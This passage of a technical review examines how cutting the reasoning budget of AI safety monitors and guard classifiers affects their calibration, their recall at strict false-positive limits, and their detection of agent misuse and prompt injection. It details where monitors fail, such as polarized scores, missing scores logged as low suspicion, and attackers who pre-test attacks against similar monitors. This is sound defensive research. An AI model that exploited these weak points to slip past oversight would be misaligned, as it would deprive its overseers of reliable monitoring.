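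Attackers add to the imbalance because they choose their cases. An attacker who can test attacks on a similar monitor will keep only those it misses, so the attacks that reach the real monitor are mostly hard cases, while most harmless traffic is routine. In the example above, the 900 easy cases could all be harmless, and the few harmful ones could all be in the other two rows, where confidence is least reliable. This is inferred rather than measured, but it means that good average calibration on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of good calibration on the cases the monitor is meant to catch.

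An operator can measure the rows separately by running labelled cases several times at the full budget and several times at the reduced one. It is best to sort the cases using half of the runs and measure confidence on the other half. If the same runs are used for both, cases that the monitor got right by luck at the full budget end up in the "solvable" row, and the cut looks more harmful than it is.

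Cases should be sorted by difficulty using the monitor's own results, not a person's judgment or another model's results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested a method that estimates confidence from a store of a model's past attempts. The questions that were hard for that particular model could be identified from its own record but not from another model's.

Live traffic has no labels, so the operator needs some other sign that a case is hard. Stated confidence is a poor sign, because in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) it remained badly calibrated on hard tasks even in large models. The models' ratings of how much effort a task required predicted their performance better and had the lowest calibration error of all the self-ratings tested. A monitor could report effort alongside its verdict with almost no extra time or compute, and the operator could escalate high-effort cases even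 when the monitor is confident. The operator would first have to check that effort ratings still predict performance at the reduced budget.

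## Safety classifiers with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues at Apple ran the most direct test of how written reasoning affects a safety monitor's scores. They had the same models judge the same cases with and without reasoning, then measured how many harmful cases each version caught when it could flag at most 1% of the harmless ones. Reasoning made most of the models more accurate, but at that limit it made all of them catch fewer harmful cases.

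### How the test worked

The models did two tasks, safety classification and hallucination detection. In the first, they labelled a user's message or an AI system's reply as safe or unsafe. In the second, they checked whether a reference text supported an answer to a question. A monitor does something similar when it compares an agent's claims with the record of its work, although hallucination detection isn't about harm.

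Chegini and colleagues used nine public safety tests, six hallucination tests and three groups of models:

- five ordinary models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters and no special training for the job
- three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B
- three models fine-tuned for the job: a safety guard with 8 billion parameters, and two hallucination detectors called Lynx.

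They trained the safety guard themselves, starting from Llama-3-8B, on about 128,000 labelled examples that all included written reasoning.

To turn reasoning off, the researchers asked the ordinary models for only a label and gave the reasoning models an empty reasoning block. The suspicion score was token-based in both cases. With Qwen2.5-32B, they checked that the two label words received nearly all of the probability and that the labels' capitalization didn't change the pattern.

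### Accuracy and recall

The table gives averages over the nine safety tests, weighted by the size of each test.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off / on | Recall at 1% false positives, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard, 8B | 76.9% / 80.6% | 40.0% / 13.8% |
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% / 65.8% | 21.7% / 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% / 77.7% | 31.8% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% / 78.9% | 33.5% / 21.7% |
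| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% / 81.9% | 32.6% / 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% / 81.8% | 36.1% / 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% / 80.6% | 31.7% / 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% / 82.4% | 39.8% / 16.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.9% / 80.2% | 39.9% / 22.3% |

The fine-tuned guard was more accurate with reasoning on, but an operator who left it on for that reason would catch fewer harmful cases when false positives are tightly limited. At a 1% limit on false positives, the guard caught 40.0% of harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The relative gap was smaller at a 5% limit (62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it) and larger at 0.1% (19.8% and 3.7%).

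Reasoning also lowered AUROC in seven of the nine models, including the fine-tuned guard (from 0.884 to 0.855). The guard therefore got worse at scoring harmful cases above harmless ones overall, not only at the very top of the scale. Accuracy doesn't show this because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

Fine-tuning widened the difference in recall between reasoning on and off. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard's recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it, compared with 29.5% and 31.8% for the Llama model it was fine-tuned from. This is surprising because all the fine-tuning examples contained reasoning.

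### Scores that crowd towards 0 and 1

With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Chegini and colleagues call this pattern polarization. With reasoning off, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have scores in that range.

Polarization alone can't reduce recall at a fixed false positive rate. If reasoning turned every score of 0.7 into 0.97 and every 0.8 into 0.98, the cases would stay in the same order, and the operator could raise the threshold and get the same results. Recall falls when the order among high-scoring cases is lost. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned guard gave 15.3% of safe cases a score above 0.5. To cut that to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold into the scores closest to 1, where false alarms and real attacks are mixed together.

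To see how the scores became so extreme, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after every token and read the score. In one case, a user made a harmless request for a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning, started with an "unsafe" score of 9%. The score fell to about 0% as the model described the request, then started to swing after the word "However". It reached 99%, a false alarm, once the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams.

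The score changed unevenly as the classifier reasoned, and at one point a single extra word moved it from 91% to 37%. If an operator had cut this reasoning short, the verdict would have depended heavily on where they stopped it.

Averaged over all the false alarms, the score also rose towards 1 as the reasoning went on. Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. But they selected these cases because the final score was above 0.5, so an average that started low was bound to rise. A fairer test would follow all the cases the model got wrong without reasoning, and part of it can be done with their data. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe cases without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others.

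This result counts against the lock-in model, in which reasoning only reinforces the first guess. But the evidence is ambiguous, because reasoning may simply have made the classifier more likely to answer "safe". With reasoning on, it raised far fewer false alarms but its overall accuracy fell, so it must have missed more of the harmful cases.

### Why one chain gives an extreme score

A score read after reasoning depends on the particular chain of reasoning the model happened to write. If the model ran again on the same case, it might write a different chain and reach the opposite verdict. Its overall probability of "unsafe" is the average over all the chains it could write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

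P(unsafe | case) = average over chains of P(unsafe | case, chain)

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives this formula and distinguishes the average from the probability the model assigns when it answers without reasoning.

Suppose 70% of the reasoning chains for a case end with a score of 0.99 and 30% end with 0.01. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, which is a reasonable score for an uncertain case. But an operator who sees only one run gets either 0.99 or 0.01, both of which look confident.

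A second example shows how this can reduce recall to zero at a strict false-positive limit. Suppose 5% of the chains for each harmless case and 90% of the chains for each harmful case end at 0.99, and the rest end at 0.01. If the monitor runs once per case, 5% of harmless cases score 0.99, the same as most harmful ones. Any threshold flags either all the cases at 0.99 or none of them, so an operator who can flag at most 1% of harmless cases can't flag anything. A single run doesn't show how often a case's chains end at 0.99, but several runs give an estimate. If the monitor runs five times and flags a case when at least three runs end at 0.99, it flags 0.12% of the harmless cases and catches 99% of the harmful ones.

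Real chains don't always disagree enough for averaging to help. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) studied a reasoning guard trained on the same collection of examples as Chegini and colleagues' guard. Taking a majority vote over several fresh chains changed its verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. With a 1% limit, a few unstable verdicts can still hurt performance a lot. But if Chegini and colleagues' guard was similarly stable, averaging over chains would leave the scores of many false alarms near 1, because nearly every chain would make the same mistake.

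Reasoning also loses information when every chain reaches the same verdict. Without reasoning, a guard might give a borderline message 0.6 and a blatant one 0.95. If the reasoning for both ends in "this is unsafe", both score about 0.99, and the operator can no longer tell which was borderline. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found something similar on questions where people reasonably disagree. Long reasoning largely determined which answer the model ranked first, but the spread of probability over the options depended mostly on the model's priors.

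### The label copies the conclusion

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model makes any further judgement when it writes the label word. The study, done mostly at Amazon, used three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on content moderation and multiple-choice questions.

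Researchers took cases where a model was almost certain of its verdict and replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different case, where it reached the opposite verdict. The label switched to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. If the label reflected the model's own view of the case, the mismatch should have lowered that probability. The label therefore mostly repeats the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability measures how clearly the text points to that conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is to be right.

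They also wrote 64 chains for each case. Depending on the model and task, 95% to 99.9% of the chains ended with a probability above 0.99, whether or not the verdict was right.

These measurements come from the models before any extra training, and reinforcement learning does not fix the problem. In the method Yaldiz and colleagues used, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and training makes those that reach the right verdict more likely. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. Training can only favour chains the model already writes, and hardly any of those end in a cautious score.

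The table shows their results on a public set of moderation prompts, after training on 500 examples.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B / 4B / 8B | ECE, 1.7B / 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% / 74.1% / 81.8% | 0.162 / 0.243 / 0.173 |
| Labels only, no reasoning | 83.7% / 87.5% / 88.1% | 0.035 / 0.053 / 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 87.8% / 89.0% / 88.8% | 0.122 / 0.110 / 0.107 |
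| The same, with a correction for the label word | 88.6% / 89.6% / 88.5% | 0.087 / 0.071 / 0.071 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the smallest model got 12.2% of its verdicts wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.122. The two numbers match because the model was almost 100% confident in nearly every verdict. Its calibration improved only because it made fewer mistakes.

The correction in the last row treats the label word separately from the reasoning. Training pushes the label's probability towards 1 when the verdict is right, and pushes the two labels towards equal probability when it is wrong. It doesn't push past equal probability, because the label would then contradict the reasoning. This lowered ECE by about a third without making the models noticeably less accurate. But Yaldiz and colleagues did not measure recall at 1% false positives, and a lower ECE doesn't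 guarantee a better ranking.

The second row may be more useful to an operator who needs a monitor that uses little compute. The 8-billion-parameter model trained to give only a label scored less than one point below the one trained to reason in accuracy, had a much lower ECE, and generated almost no text. For the smallest model, leaving out reasoning lowered accuracy by about four points.

Other researchers have found the same problem with reinforcement learning outside moderation. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, report that a widely used version of reinforcement learning often makes models assign higher probability to wrong answers than to right ones, which damages the ranking as well as the calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, so it also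 separates the two.

### Stated scores improve with reasoning

Chegini and colleagues also had QwQ-32B output a confidence score from 0 to 100 alongside its label. This gave them a token-based score and a stated score from the same prompt.

| QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated score | 10.0% | 15.5% |

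Reasoning made the token-based score worse and the stated score better, as we expected from the question-answering experiments. When the model states a number, it can take into account doubts it wrote down while reasoning, whereas the label word mostly repeats the conclusion.

Stated scores still did badly because they were too coarse. Over whole tests, the two kinds of score ranked cases similarly, with rank correlations above 0.8 on average. But if a model gives its highest score, 95, to 3% of harmless cases, the operator cannot flag only 1% of them. At the 1% limit, the stated score caught nothing on four of the nine tests with reasoning on and on five with reasoning off.

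Some results differed from the averages. On one moderation test, the stated score with reasoning caught 29.0% of harmful cases, more than either token-based score. Asking for a confidence number may also have changed how QwQ reasoned, since its token-based recall with reasoning was 16.8% when the prompt asked for one and 8.1% with the ordinary prompt. An operator who can't turn off a monitor's reasoning should therefore test both kinds of score on their own cases.

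### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning improved recall at a 1% false positive rate on some of the hallucination tests. The most striking exception was CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research. The table shows results for QwQ-32B. A false positive is a supported answer that the model flagged as unsupported. The last column averages the scores with reasoning on and off.

| Test | Accuracy, off / on | False positives at a threshold of 0.5, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off / on / averaged |
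|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 85.1% / 94.8% | 2.4% | 26.6% / 70.6% / 79.2% |
| HaluEval | 84.8% / 86.1% | 5.9% | 66.2% / 45.9% / 69.0% |
| FinanceBench | 60.2% / 89.5% | 12.4% | 10.2% / 15.8% / 18.0% |
| RAGTruth | 83.6% / 77.8% | 23.0% | 14.4% / 10.6% / 16.2% |
| PubMedQA | 89.6% / 83.7% | 27.6% | 54.0% / 23.6% / 55.0% |
| DROP | 54.7% / 80.4% | 31.2% | 7.0% / 6.4% / 7.2% |
| Weighted average | 81.4% / 85.8% | 10.3% | 51.8% / 39.2% / 58.0% |

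Chegini and colleagues attribute the CovidQA result to its low false positive rate. With reasoning on, QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers, so few of them received top scores alongside the unsupported answers. Once the false positive limit rose to 3%, above that 2.4% rate, recall jumped to 93.2%. When scores are polarized, an operator can estimate in advance whether reasoning will be usable by checking what share of harmless cases the monitor flags at a threshold of 0.5. If that share is well above the limit, the threshold needed to meet the limit will fall among the scores of harmless cases that the monitor confidently flagged.

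On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy from 60% to 90%. With false positives limited to 1%, recall rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%, but with a 15% limit it rose from 29.6% to 92.0%. Reasoning made the model much better at classifying these cases, but a strict limit can conceal this because the improvement was not usable at the highest confidence scores.

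The weighted average makes reasoning look worse on these tests than it would if each test counted equally. With equal weighting, QwQ's recall at 1% would average nearly the same without reasoning (29.7%) as with it (28.8%). Equal weighting makes little difference on the safety tests, where the fine-tuned guard would still catch 42.6% without reasoning and 12.1% with it.

A guard can often recognise a harmful chat message from its wording, so reasoning adds little. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its instructions, or connects a password in one file with an upload 50 steps later, probably has a task more like FinanceBench. The accuracy lost by turning reasoning off for that task could far outweigh the benefit of finer scores.

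### Remedies

Chegini and colleagues averaged each case's scores with reasoning on and off, giving them equal weight. On the hallucination tests, this raised QwQ's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 58.0%, higher than in either mode alone, and kept the accuracy gain from reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen's recall rose to 55.9%, from 51.3% without reasoning and 35.0% with it.

The method works because the two scores carry different information. Scores with reasoning are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so adding them to the quick scores separates the cases into two groups by verdict, and the quick scores rank the cases within each group. On CovidQA, for example, reasoning removed most of the false alarms and the quick scores helped rank what was left.

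Averaging helped much less on the safety tests. For the five ordinary models, it gave recall at 1% within about 3 points of the result without reasoning, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An operator who screens chat messages at a strict limit would gain little from adding reasoning. An operator who already uses reasoning can add the score without reasoning for almost no extra compute, since the model only has to read the prompt once more and doesn't generate any text.

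The other remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and the required certainty set at 90%, recall at 1% on a test of real chat messages rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction probably helps because the model then ends more of its doubtful reasoning chains in "safe", so fewer false alarms get the highest scores. It had less effect with reasoning off. The models still did better overall without reasoning, although K2-Think's 55.0% is higher than the 49.4% it reached on that test with neither reasoning nor the instruction.

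Making the model list reasons for both labels before answering helped only slightly. On one safety test, Llama-3-8B caught about 21% of harmful cases this way, compared with 15.9% with ordinary reasoning and 44.0% with no reasoning. Considering alternatives made a large difference to stated confidence in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, but it can do much less for a token-based score, because the label word still matches whichever label the reasoning favors.

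An operator could also average over several chains, which requires running the monitor several times. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does this for each possible answer, but its method is meant to pick better answers and deliberately exaggerates the differences between them. *STEP* (2026) proposes a method for multiple-choice problems that needs less compute. It divides one finished chain into steps, reads the answer probabilities after each step and bases its score on the whole path. A path that starts near zero and ends at 99%, as in the YouTube example, would look different from one that was high throughout. No one has tested whether that difference separates false alarms from real attacks.

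### Newer models and harder cases

Chegini and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In the closest follow-up on safety, Na tested small guard models. At a 1% false positive rate, a reasoning guard with about 1.2 billion parameters caught 10.1% of harmful cases, while a guard a third of its size that outputs only labels caught 44.8%. Chegini and colleagues found similar rates, 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. But Na's two guards have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between them.

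Na also made a fairer comparison by training one 1.2-billion-parameter model both with and without reasoning. Its F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning did not improve detection. Na then trained a probe to predict the verdict from the reasoning guard's activations. The probe's average confidence that a case was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end, which suggests that the verdict was largely set before the guard wrote its argument. Chegini and colleagues found that scores rose during reasoning, but they took their scores from the label words and looked only at false alarms. An average over other cases can also stay flat while individual scores rise and fall.

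Polarization varies among reasoning models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on science questions, found less of it in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but not in gpt-oss or Magistral. It suggests that models keep more graded probabilities if their training encourages them to explore several options. Yaldiz and colleagues found extreme polarization in small Qwen3 models on a moderation task, so the task or the model's size probably matters too. An operator can't assume that a result for one model family will hold for another, or even for the same family on a different task.

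Public benchmarks are also unreliable for judging performance at 1% false positives. A test with 400 harmless cases allows only four false alarms. If a few harmful messages are mislabelled as harmless, a monitor that correctly scores them 0.99 can use up all four. This could make reasoning look worse than it is, since a more accurate model would catch more of the mislabelled messages. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain a fall from 40.0% to 13.8% averaged over nine tests.

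The comparison also has only two settings, full reasoning and none, so it can't show whether half the reasoning would produce half the polarization. In the token-by-token readings, scores seem to become extreme well before the reasoning ends, but those readings cover only false alarms. An operator who wants to shorten a monitor's reasoning without removing it would have to set a separate threshold for each length and measure recall at that threshold.

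## How much detection a monitor loses with a smaller reasoning budget

Several teams have tested monitors with reasoning budgets between full and none. They measured how well the monitors detected harm, but not whether the monitors' confidence matched their accuracy, so their results can't show directly whether a budget cut makes the confidence scores misleading. The results can still help estimate how much confidence would need to fall to match the loss in accuracy. If a cut lowers a monitor's accuracy by 1 point, its overconfidence can grow by at most 1 point unless its confidence also rises.

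Most studies of guard models report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is calculated from the guard's labels, so it would be the same whether the guard was 51% or 99% confident in each one. It also depends on how common harm is. A guard that catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.86 if half the cases are harmful, but only 0.003 if 1 in 10,000 is. The difference in F1 between two budgets on the same test is therefore more useful to an operator than either value alone.

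### One sentence of reasoning or fifteen

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) tested how much reasoning a guard model needs by training Llama-3.1-8B to reason at different lengths. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, first explained each label in the training data, using 15 sentences on average. It then shortened the explanations to between one and ten sentences, and the researchers trained a separate guard on each version.

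| Reasoning before the verdict | F1, standard safety tests | F1, custom policies | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.845 | – |
| One sentence (about 15 tokens) | 0.841 | 0.854 | 34.9% |
| Unrestricted (about 300 tokens) | 0.841 | 0.878 | 170.7% |

On the standard tests, one sentence of reasoning was as good as fifteen, and neither was much better than no reasoning. On the custom policies (rules the guard was not trained on), one sentence gave only about a quarter of the improvement that full reasoning did.

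Nearly all of that difference came from CoSA, a test whose policies can contradict the guard's training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. F1 on CoSA was 0.818 with no reasoning, 0.837 with one sentence of reasoning and 0.882 with full reasoning. A guard probably needs more reasoning to apply a policy that overrides its training than to apply rules it learned from thousands of examples. Full reasoning also did best on CoSA in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, but one sentence beat full reasoning on the other set of custom policies (0.866 against 0.830).

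The average on the standard tests is flat, but results on individual tests moved in opposite directions. On XSTest, F1 rose from 0.879 with no reasoning to 0.923 with one sentence and 0.938 with full reasoning. On the responses in Aegis 2.0, it fell from 0.812 to 0.805 and then 0.770 with the same increases in reasoning. A budget cut that makes no difference on average could therefore raise or lower F1 by several points for an operator whose traffic resembles one of these tests.

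Each row of the table describes a different trained model, so the table doesn't show what happens when an operator turns off reasoning in an existing monitor. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this on a guard they had trained with reasoning on half its examples and without it on the other half. On the standard tests, its F1 was 0.846 with reasoning on and 0.847 with it off. On custom policies, turning reasoning off lowered F1 from 0.868 to 0.855. Even then, the guard did better than the one that had never trained on reasoning, so some of the benefit of learning to reason seems to remain when reasoning is off.

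### Cutting hidden reasoning steps

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) cut the budget of a single trained guard, CoLaGuard, which reasons without writing out its steps. An ordinary reasoning guard writes a word, reads it back and writes the next one. CoLaGuard feeds its internal state back as its next input, blended with a weighted average of the words it would be likely to write. It does this six times and then gives its labels. During training, it first wrote full explanations, and the researchers then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time.

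They took the finished 8-billion-parameter guard and made it answer after fewer steps.

| Hidden steps | F1 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92% | 236 ms |
| 2 | 82.31% | 256 ms |
| 4 | 82.43% | 294 ms |
| 6 | 83.78% | 342 ms |

Removing all six steps saved 31% of the time and lowered F1 by 2.9 points. Sai and colleagues conclude that each step contributes to the decision. However, the guard always answered after six steps in the final stage of training, so part of the loss may come from stopping earlier than it did in that stage. Sreedhar and colleagues trained their guard both with and without reasoning, and its scores on the standard tests did not fall when they turned reasoning off. An operator who expects to vary a monitor's budget should therefore try to use one trained at each budget.

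Sai and colleagues also compared the guard's average internal states on harmful and harmless cases. The two averages started close together and moved apart with each step. If the label probabilities follow the same pattern, stopping early would make the guard's scores less extreme, which is appropriate because its detection also gets worse. But many individual cases can stay closer to the wrong average even as the two averages move apart, so an operator would still need to check the probabilities directly.

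The measured slowdown from written reasoning depends heavily on how researchers time it. GuardReasoner trained on the same data as CoLaGuard and matched its F1, but writes about 290 tokens per case. It took 4.4 seconds, about 40 times as long as Llama Guard 3, which gives only a label. Sreedhar and colleagues found an overhead of only 170.7% for explanations of about the same length, probably because they averaged over many cases that eight chips processed together. If an agent has to wait for each verdict, the time for a single case matters more than that average.

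### Whether the tests are too easy

Na compared one model trained with and without reasoning and found almost no difference in F1. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole text in one pass and outputs only labels. Its average F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 and 82.50 for the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner, and it used about a hundredth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter version. Na suggests that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation may not require reasoning at all.

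Several of Na's other results suggest that the tests are easy. A single weighted sum of the encoder's internal values separated harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.926. The encoder reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, and 80.56 after Na corrupted 30% of its training labels. It matched the smaller GuardReasoner even when reading only 512 tokens of each case. A model can probably recognise most of the harm in these tests from the wording.

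Sreedhar and colleagues' results on custom policies also support this explanation, because reasoning helped more when the guard had to apply an unfamiliar rule. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply or require looking something up. A small loss on a moderation test is therefore weak evidence that an operator can safely cut the reasoning budget of a monitor that follows an agent through a long task.

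Na also argues that a guard on a robot must give its verdict within one control step, and that a chain of about a hundred tokens could miss that deadline. This is plausible, but Na bases it on the number of steps, not on a test with a robot.

### Monitors that watch agents

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In others, the agent reads a malicious instruction in a source such as an email and follows it. We might expect reasoning to help more here than on single chat messages, because the monitor has to connect several parts of the record.

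The study tested four monitoring prompts, each in two versions, a short one limited to 30 output tokens and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning with a limit of 600. The table shows how well each monitor separated harmful from harmless runs when the user had split up the goal.

| Monitoring prompt | Gemma 4 26B, AUROC without / with reasoning | Qwen3.6 27B, AUROC without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
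| Plain question | 0.945 / 0.958 | 0.966 / 0.962 |
| With a list of harm categories | 0.937 / 0.958 | 0.965 / 0.945 |
| With example questions | 0.839 / 0.875 | 0.922 / 0.898 |
| With example agent tasks | 0.907 / 0.925 | 0.939 / 0.923 |

Reasoning raised Gemma's AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 and used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens. It lowered Qwen's AUROC by 0.004 to 0.024 and used 38 to 113 times as many. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for similar monitors on these records are about 0.02 wide. The total cost rose by a smaller factor than the number of output tokens, because a monitor rereads the earlier messages at every check whether or not it reasons.

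These results don't show that long reasoning is useless for monitoring agents. Pramod and colleagues turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning, so the test compared a short, prompted explanation with none. The four prompts also showed the monitor only the user's messages and the tools' outputs, not what the agent said or did in response.

That restriction mattered far more than the reasoning did when the attack came through something the agent read. In those runs, the harmful and harmless records both contained the malicious instruction and differed only in whether the agent obeyed it.

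| Monitor, on runs with a malicious instruction | Gemma 4 AUROC | Qwen3.6 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no reasoning | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Plain question, with reasoning | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| Shown the agent's messages and asked about its latest action, no reasoning | 0.852 | 0.987 |

Before paying for more reasoning, an operator with a small budget should therefore check what the monitor is given to read and what it is told to judge.

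When Pramod and colleagues left Qwen's built-in reasoning on, the monitor used up its output limit before giving a score, and their software recorded every missing score as the lowest possible suspicion. With the plain question, AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance, compared with 0.967 when the built-in reasoning was off. In a live system, this failure would look like a day without suspicious activity. It was still visible in the number of different scores the monitor gave, which fell from 303 to 10. An operator can track that number after every budget change without labelled cases.

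Taking fewer samples can also reduce detection by leaving fewer thresholds to choose from. Most monitors in the benchmark averaged five scores between 1 and 10 at each check, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only one whole number. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless runs, above the study's 10% limit, while a threshold of 10 flagged none. The monitor therefore had to use 10 and caught only 55% of harmful runs, despite an AUROC of about 0.945. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave a single score per check and still caught about 96% with the same kinds of prompt. A single sample is sometimes enough, but an operator has to check that some threshold gives a false positive rate near the limit.

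Even 10% is far more than most operators could tolerate. Most of Pramod and colleagues' monitors had a usable threshold at a limit of 10%, but at 2%, five of six results for Gemma's main monitors had no usable threshold.

### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

OpenAI found a clearer benefit from giving the monitor more compute. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in which a monitor has to determine, for example, whether an agent cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. When several monitors judged GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning models among them did better at higher reasoning effort. The research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that this also holds when a weak monitor watches a strong agent, the usual arrangement in AI control.

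With o4-mini as the agent, raising the monitor's effort improved detection more when the monitor could read o4-mini's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions and answers. This implies that a monitor with access to the agent's reasoning also loses more detection when an operator lowers the monitor's effort. Access is still worth giving, because OpenAI found that reading the agent's reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting.

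OpenAI's results might differ from those of Pramod and colleagues for at least two reasons. OpenAI varied the effort of models trained to reason, whereas Pramod and colleagues used the prompt to ask for short explanations. OpenAI's monitors also often had to explain why an agent behaved as it did, and the evidence could be anywhere in a long chain of reasoning. Neither experiment separates the effects of these two differences, so an operator should give more weight to the experiment whose setup is closer to their own monitor's.

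OpenAI found that agents that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. An operator who lowers an agent's reasoning effort to save money therefore also gives the monitor less evidence, even if the monitor's own budget stays the same. A monitor that was well calibrated before the change may then be overconfident, because a short record can look as free of misbehavior as a long one but is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well.

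An operator can recover some of the evidence by questioning the agent afterwards, for example about whether it did anything suspicious, and letting the monitor read the reasoning the agent writes before it replies. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this helped most when the agent had originally used little reasoning. Giving the monitor only the agent's reply helped less. The operator needs to generate this extra reasoning only in cases that need a closer look, but has to keep the original conversation available.

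OpenAI also found that a smaller agent working at higher effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. Running the smaller agent this way uses more compute in total, so an operator can't judge how much compute monitoring adds from the monitor's usage alone.

### Verdicts before the work is finished

A streaming guard checks a reply while the AI system is still writing it, so the product can stop harmful text before the user sees the rest. The guard therefore works from incomplete text and checks each reply many times. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless text at each check and makes 70 checks on one reply. If the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999^70, or 6.8%, of harmless replies at least once. Keeping that figure at 1% would require a false-flag rate of about 0.014% per check. Errors on neighbouring words are not independent, so the real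 increase would be smaller, but a threshold that works on finished replies would still be too low for repeated checks.

Pramod and colleagues' monitors gave verdicts after messages rather than words, but the results still show the possible drawbacks of early verdicts. For each harmful run, the researchers marked a window from the agent's first harmful step to the action that completed the harmful goal. A flag inside this window can still stop the harm, while an earlier flag interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything harmful.

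One of Pramod and colleagues' monitors, built on Gemma, read the conversation so far and rated the agent's latest action. It flagged 96% of the harmful runs in which the user had split up a harmful goal. Its first flag came before the window in 74% of them and inside the window in only 21%. They had set its threshold to flag 10% of 58 harmless runs, but it flagged 13% of new harmless runs.

Many of the early flags were reasonable. The researchers examined 21 of them from three monitors. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as researching a target, which the researchers didn't label as harm. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, and one had no good basis.

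Reasoning barely changed AUROC, but it did affect when the monitor first flagged harmful runs. With Gemma and the plain question, the share of harmful runs first flagged inside the window rose from 14% to 26% when the monitor reasoned first. With the list of harm categories, it rose from 6% to 24%. With Qwen, the share fell from 23% to 21% for the plain question and from 22% to 7% for the list. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same runs they used for the results, which raised Gemma's share by about 12 points on average. An operator who compares two budgets only by AUROC could miss a large change in when the monitor intervenes.

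Pramod and colleagues tested how often an early flag stops a run that would have ended safely. They copied the harmful runs and changed the agent's response so that it refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, nearly always before the refusal. These flags were false alarms about what the agent did, and their rate was several times the 10% that the thresholds allowed on ordinary harmless runs. An operator may still want to know about those users, because their requests were part of a harmful plan. If an early flag only pauses the agent's next risky action while a slower check runs, a false alarm delays the task instead of ending it.

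## Confidence of smaller guard models and activation probes

An operator can also cut compute by replacing a monitor with a smaller model, or with a probe that reads activations another model has already computed. A smaller monitor usually makes more mistakes, so its confidence should be lower. In the few comparisons where monitors differ in little besides size, confidence tends to fall by less than accuracy, but a monitor's training can matter much more than its size.

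### How overconfident guard models are

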